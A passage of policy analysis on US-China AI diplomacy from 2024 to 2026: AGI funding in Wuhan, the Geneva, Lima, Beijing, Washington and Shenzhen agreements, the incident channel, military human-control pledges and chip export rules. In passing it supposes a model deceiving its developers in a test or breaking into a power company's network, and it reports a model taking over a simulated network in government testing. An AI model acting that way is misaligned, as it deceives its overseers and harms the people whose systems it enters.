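The state does fund AGI research, but the Wuhan projects are small by American standards. The city's main AI computing center had 400 petaflops in September 2024, about as much as 400 Nvidia H100 chips if the center counts operations in the usual way for AI training. All of Wuhan's computing networks were due to reach a combined 30 exaflops in 2025, equivalent to roughly 30,000 H100s. Chan says American data centers now use hundreds of thousands of AI chips. Hannas and colleagues would answer that China is trying other routes to AGI, which may need less computing. That is possible, but a government in a desperate race would probably also put far more into the large models that have brought most of the recent progress.

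Some of the disagreement is about translation. The usual Chinese term for AGI, *tongyong rengong zhineng*, can also mean general-purpose AI, a much less dramatic goal. In April 2023 the Politburo, the party's leadership body, called for attention to the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng*, which readers who translate the term as AGI will take as an endorsement of that goal. Lu, however, writes that China's strategic documents do not explicitly use the concept of AGI.

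Some Chinese company leaders are less ambiguous about AGI. Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* (2026) names DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, as exceptions in an industry that talks less about AGI than its American rivals do. Xiao adds Tang Jie, a co-founder of the AI company Z.ai. But their ambitions are evidence about the race between companies, as OpenAI's are in the United States. Beijing may be starting to treat their work as a strategic asset. In July 2026 it was reportedly considering export restrictions on advanced Chinese models, according to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), although the heads of the labs said nobody had pressed them to stop publishing their models.

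China seems to have state-funded AGI research and companies that want to build AGI, but no crash program. An American crash program could still lead the Chinese government to speed up the research it already funds.

Washington has had that effect on China's chip industry. China set out plans in 2014 to lead the world in semiconductors, but Chan says two rounds of American restrictions, on Huawei and then on advanced chips in 2022 and 2023, pushed the effort "into high gear". He calls the result a "Manhattan Project-like program". Nvidia had at least 90 percent of China's AI chip market before 2023, and by 2025 Chinese chips had 41 percent. However, the controls forced China to replace products it had been buying, whereas an American AGI program would take nothing away from China at first. Beijing might therefore react less strongly to an AGI program, or far more strongly if it believed the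 program would soon produce superintelligence.

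## What have the two governments agreed while competing?

American and Chinese officials have reached several agreements about AI since 2024, while their countries' companies competed and Washington tightened its chip controls. None of them limits what either country may build.

| Date | Meeting | Result | Kind of agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Officials in Geneva | A first exchange of views | Talks, held once |
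| November 2024 | Biden and Xi in Lima | Humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Unchecked pledge |
| May 2026 | Trump and Xi in Beijing | A promise to start a government dialogue on AI | Talks |
| September 2026 | Trump and Xi in Washington | A standing dialogue and a promise to open a channel for AI incidents | Talks and warnings |
| November 2026 | Trump and Xi in Shenzhen | Humans should be involved in major military decisions, by the American account | Unchecked pledge, if China agrees that it made one |

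### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2023 to hold official talks on AI, and their delegations met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025) describes the results as modest. The two sides issued no joint statement and started no joint projects. The Americans complained about misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese complained about chip controls, according to *China Announces New U.S.-China AI Dialogue After Trump Visit* in Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy.

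The delegations were also badly matched. Washington sent technical experts led by Tarun Chhabra of the White House and Seth Center of the State Department, while China's team included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. The Foreign Ministry's department for North America led the Chinese side. Geopolitechs infers that Beijing saw the talks mainly as a way to steady the overall relationship, as it had seen earlier climate talks, while Washington wanted to manage specific dangers.

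Six months later in Lima, Biden and Xi made their pledge about nuclear weapons. Beijing and the White House published almost the same wording, so both sides clearly accepted it. But the pledge required little of either. The United States had adopted the rule for its own forces in 2022, and in May 2024 an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to do the same.

Unofficial talks had covered some of these topics earlier. In October 2019, the Brookings Institution in Washington and Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy began a Track II dialogue on AI and international security. Fu Ying led the Chinese side, and John Allen, a retired Marine general who was then president of Brookings, led the American one. Participants discussed which targets AI-enabled weapons should never attack and how closely humans should supervise such weapons. They also worked on a shared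 glossary of AI terms, which was useful because even the Chinese term for AGI has two meanings.

The dialogue may have made the Lima pledge easier by showing that Chinese experts did not object to the idea. The dialogue is hard to credit with more than that, because American officials already had the policy and were asking China to match it.

### Two years without official talks

In August 2024 the two governments agreed to hold a second round of AI talks, but more than a year after Biden left office they still had not held it. Xiao called it remarkable that the two leading AI powers had gone more than two years without official talks.

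This gap seems to have resulted from reluctance in Washington rather than from the USCC's AGI proposal, which was published during it. Geopolitechs describes the second Trump administration as lukewarm about a safety dialogue and more interested in chip controls. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), a newspaper report, quotes someone who had urged Trump's transition team to continue the talks. This person recalled that the team's view was "far more laissez-faire" and that it did not seem very interested.

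### Beijing and Washington, 2026

On 19 May 2026, after Trump's visit to Beijing that month, Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Guo Jiakun said the two presidents had "agreed to hold dialogue between the two governments" on AI, according to the Chinese government website gov.cn. The White House had not yet formally announced the agreement. When Fox News asked whether the two countries might agree on guardrails, Trump said he wanted some, but that it was "a little hard to say, 'Let's put on guardrails,' when we are competing".

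Officials then took four months to meet. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) cited a Reuters report that the governments were planning their first AI dialogue under Trump. The two sides discussed AI during trade consultations the weekend before Xi's state visit to Washington, according to Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026).

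The visit ended on 25 September, and each government published an account of the results, the White House in *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026) and China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs in *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026). The two accounts are very similar on AI. Both describe a dialogue on "risks and benefits" and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. Both also refer to the "next exchange", which suggests that the governments count the September discussions as the first.

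The two governments' accounts differ slightly. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House as saying that the countries had "established" the dialogue and would meet again "by November 2026". The Chinese ministry wrote that they had agreed to establish it and would meet "in November 2026". The White House also said both leaders had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence". The Chinese text refers to AI throughout and does not mention this agreement.

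AI is seventh on the Chinese list, which also includes drug enforcement and two giant pandas for Zoo Atlanta. The two militaries also agreed to finish a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs at the summit, though analysts thought the new working groups could help stop disputes from escalating.

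The incident channel is the most practical result so far, but the governments have explained very little about it. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, wrote that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report and what each side would tell the other. According to Stan, the United States had earlier proposed alerts for AI incidents that threaten national security. Such alerts could cover a model that breaks into a power company's network, but perhaps not one that deceives its developers in a test, although the deception might be the better early warning.

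As of 17 November, nobody had publicly explained who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026). Staffing matters because hotlines have failed before. In February 2023, China's defense minister declined a call from the American defense secretary after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon. An AI channel would also depend on private labs, which will often be the first to know that their models have done something dangerous. In those cases, the channel works only if the lab tells its government and the government is willing to tell its main rival.

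Xiao had proposed emergency contacts of this kind three weeks before the summit, which suggests that the idea was already acceptable to well-connected people in Beijing. The idea probably did not come from her, because a senior American official had told reporters in May that the White House wanted a communication channel for AI.

### Shenzhen

Bessent, who leads the AI talks for the United States, said on 10 November that the coming summit in Shenzhen would "advance" the new dialogue. He expected the countries to compare how they test advanced models before release, according to *US-China AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news story on his speech. This comparison would be useful, since governments that measure danger differently will struggle to agree on what is dangerous.

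Trump and Xi met on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The next day, Bessent said on CNBC that the presidents had agreed that "humans should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, also quotes a narrower version from the same interview, that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". Only the broader version would cover a single drone choosing a target, and almost every major operation already has a human who orders it.

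China has not clearly confirmed either version. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, reports that Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against AI's safety risks and "ensure that AI always remains under human control". That is compatible with Bessent's pledge, but Xi was describing what the countries should do, and the account does not mention weapons or the military. The Foreign Ministry did not cover the subject at its 20 November press conference, but this is weak evidence either way because the ministry posted the transcript before news of Bessent's remarks appeared.

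Trump gave a third account. He told NBC that he and Xi thought it good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to an aggregator's report, BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). His remarks did not suggest that they had just agreed on a specific military rule. Nine days after the meeting, neither government had explained how the pledge would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Until Beijing publishes something similar, as it did after Lima, the pledge is best treated as an American description of a conversation.

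It is also unclear whether the dialogue session due in November took place. The governments may count the presidents' conversation as that session, since Bessent had said the meeting would advance the dialogue, or officials may have met without announcing it. A missed deadline would matter more than usual because the dialogue so far consists almost entirely of regular meetings.

Trump and Xi are due to meet in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami, which would be their fourth meeting this year. The issues left for that meeting are mostly about trade, including tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each country and the future of a tariff truce that expires in January.

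### Why did the talks resume?

Bessent attributed the talks to American strength. In a CNBC interview in May 2026, he called the United States "the undisputed leader" in AI and said the two countries would discuss guardrails. His next sentence is broken in the transcript that Geopolitechs published, but he seems to have said this was because "the Chinese are substantially behind us". He immediately added that China had a very advanced AI industry, and referred to "the two A.I. superpowers". A country that thinks another superpower can harm it has reason enough to want talks, even if it is not ahead.

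The US lead also doesn't explain the timing of the talks well. The United States was ahead throughout the two years without talks, and by Graylin's estimate its lead was much shorter by 2026. If a long lead made China more willing to negotiate, talks should have been easier to arrange before the lead shrank.

The leverage argument also depends on China having been the reluctant side. There is little sign that it was, and it was the US government that changed its mind. Both governments said in 2024 that they wanted to continue the talks. Prominent Chinese experts publicly asked for cooperation months before the Beijing summit, and the Chinese government was quick to announce the dialogue in May.

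Alarm about new models is a better explanation for that change. Officials attributed the revived talks to shared alarm in Beijing and Washington over Mythos, a powerful model from Anthropic, according to *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk*. In April an early version, Claude Mythos Preview, became the first model to take over a small simulated company network run by British government testers, the UK AI Security Institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (December 2026). Bessent named Mythos in the May interview and said the talks should keep such models away from "non-state actors", such as criminals and terrorists. Both governments would have reason to fear those groups whichever country was ahead.

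This explanation partly overlaps with Bessent's, because Mythos is an American model and a Chinese official frightened by it was in a sense frightened by the American lead. China's concessions help distinguish the two explanations. A country negotiating under pressure should make concessions it had previously refused. So far, China has committed to talk, to open a channel and perhaps to repeat a principle about human control, and Chinese experts had already been asking for most of this. The American lead may have made Beijing more attentive, but it has not yet led China to make a major concession.

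Trump agreed to the dialogue two months before a July conference in Shanghai. Asia Times reported that some Chinese commentators nevertheless cited the AI partnerships China formed with 28 countries at that conference as evidence that Washington wanted talks because it was losing.

Trade probably shaped the talks more than either government admits. Bessent negotiates with China on both tariffs and AI, and his team discussed the incident channel and the tariff cuts at the same September meetings. Presidents like to announce something at a summit, and an AI dialogue is a smaller concession than lowering tariffs or selling China better chips. This would help explain why the results have been vague and have mostly come at summits. The link to trade also makes them fragile, because the dialogue could end if the trade truce does.

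### The chip rule in the week of the summit

The US and Chinese presidents met in Shenzhen on 19 November even though the US had further restricted China's access to advanced AI chips three days earlier. The Commerce Department's new rule covers chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies had been renting computing power that they could not build at home. The rule took effect on the day of the summit, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026).

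Xiao had asked both governments to avoid this timing, and the rule could slow Chinese AI development considerably. The Chinese lab Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips, according to unnamed sources in The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (November 2026).

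Beijing objected to the rule but still went ahead with the meeting. On 17 November, Guo called the rule "typical economic coercion and long-arm jurisdiction" and said China would do what was necessary to protect its interests, according to *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Guo Jiakun’s Regular Press Conference on November 17, 2026*. When a reporter told him at the next day's press conference that Nvidia had stopped shipping its H200 chip to China, he said only that China had already made its position clear. Two days after condemning the rule, China called for closer coordination on AI safety. Similarly, in 2024 its delegation objected to the chip controls in Geneva, and Xi still made the nuclear pledge in Lima.

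American rhetoric about a race has not kept China out of talks either. Xi agreed to the dialogue six months after Trump compared the Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, and he met Trump in Shenzhen six weeks after the Super Intelligence Force was announced.

Xi had other reasons not to cancel. He was hosting the region's leaders, he held a three-way summit with Trump and Vladimir Putin on the same day, and the tariff truce was about to run out. The agreements at stake were also easy to keep. It is unknown whether China would accept a demanding one under the same pressure, partly because Washington has not offered one. Michael Kratsios, Trump's science adviser, said in September that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, Trump rejected global regulation of AI while Xi called for cooperation on safety, according to Euronews'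 *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

China sometimes walks away from talks. In July 2024 it suspended nuclear arms control talks with the United States because of American weapons sales to Taiwan. It did not extend the suspension to AI, and the following month it agreed to a second round of AI talks, which never took place.
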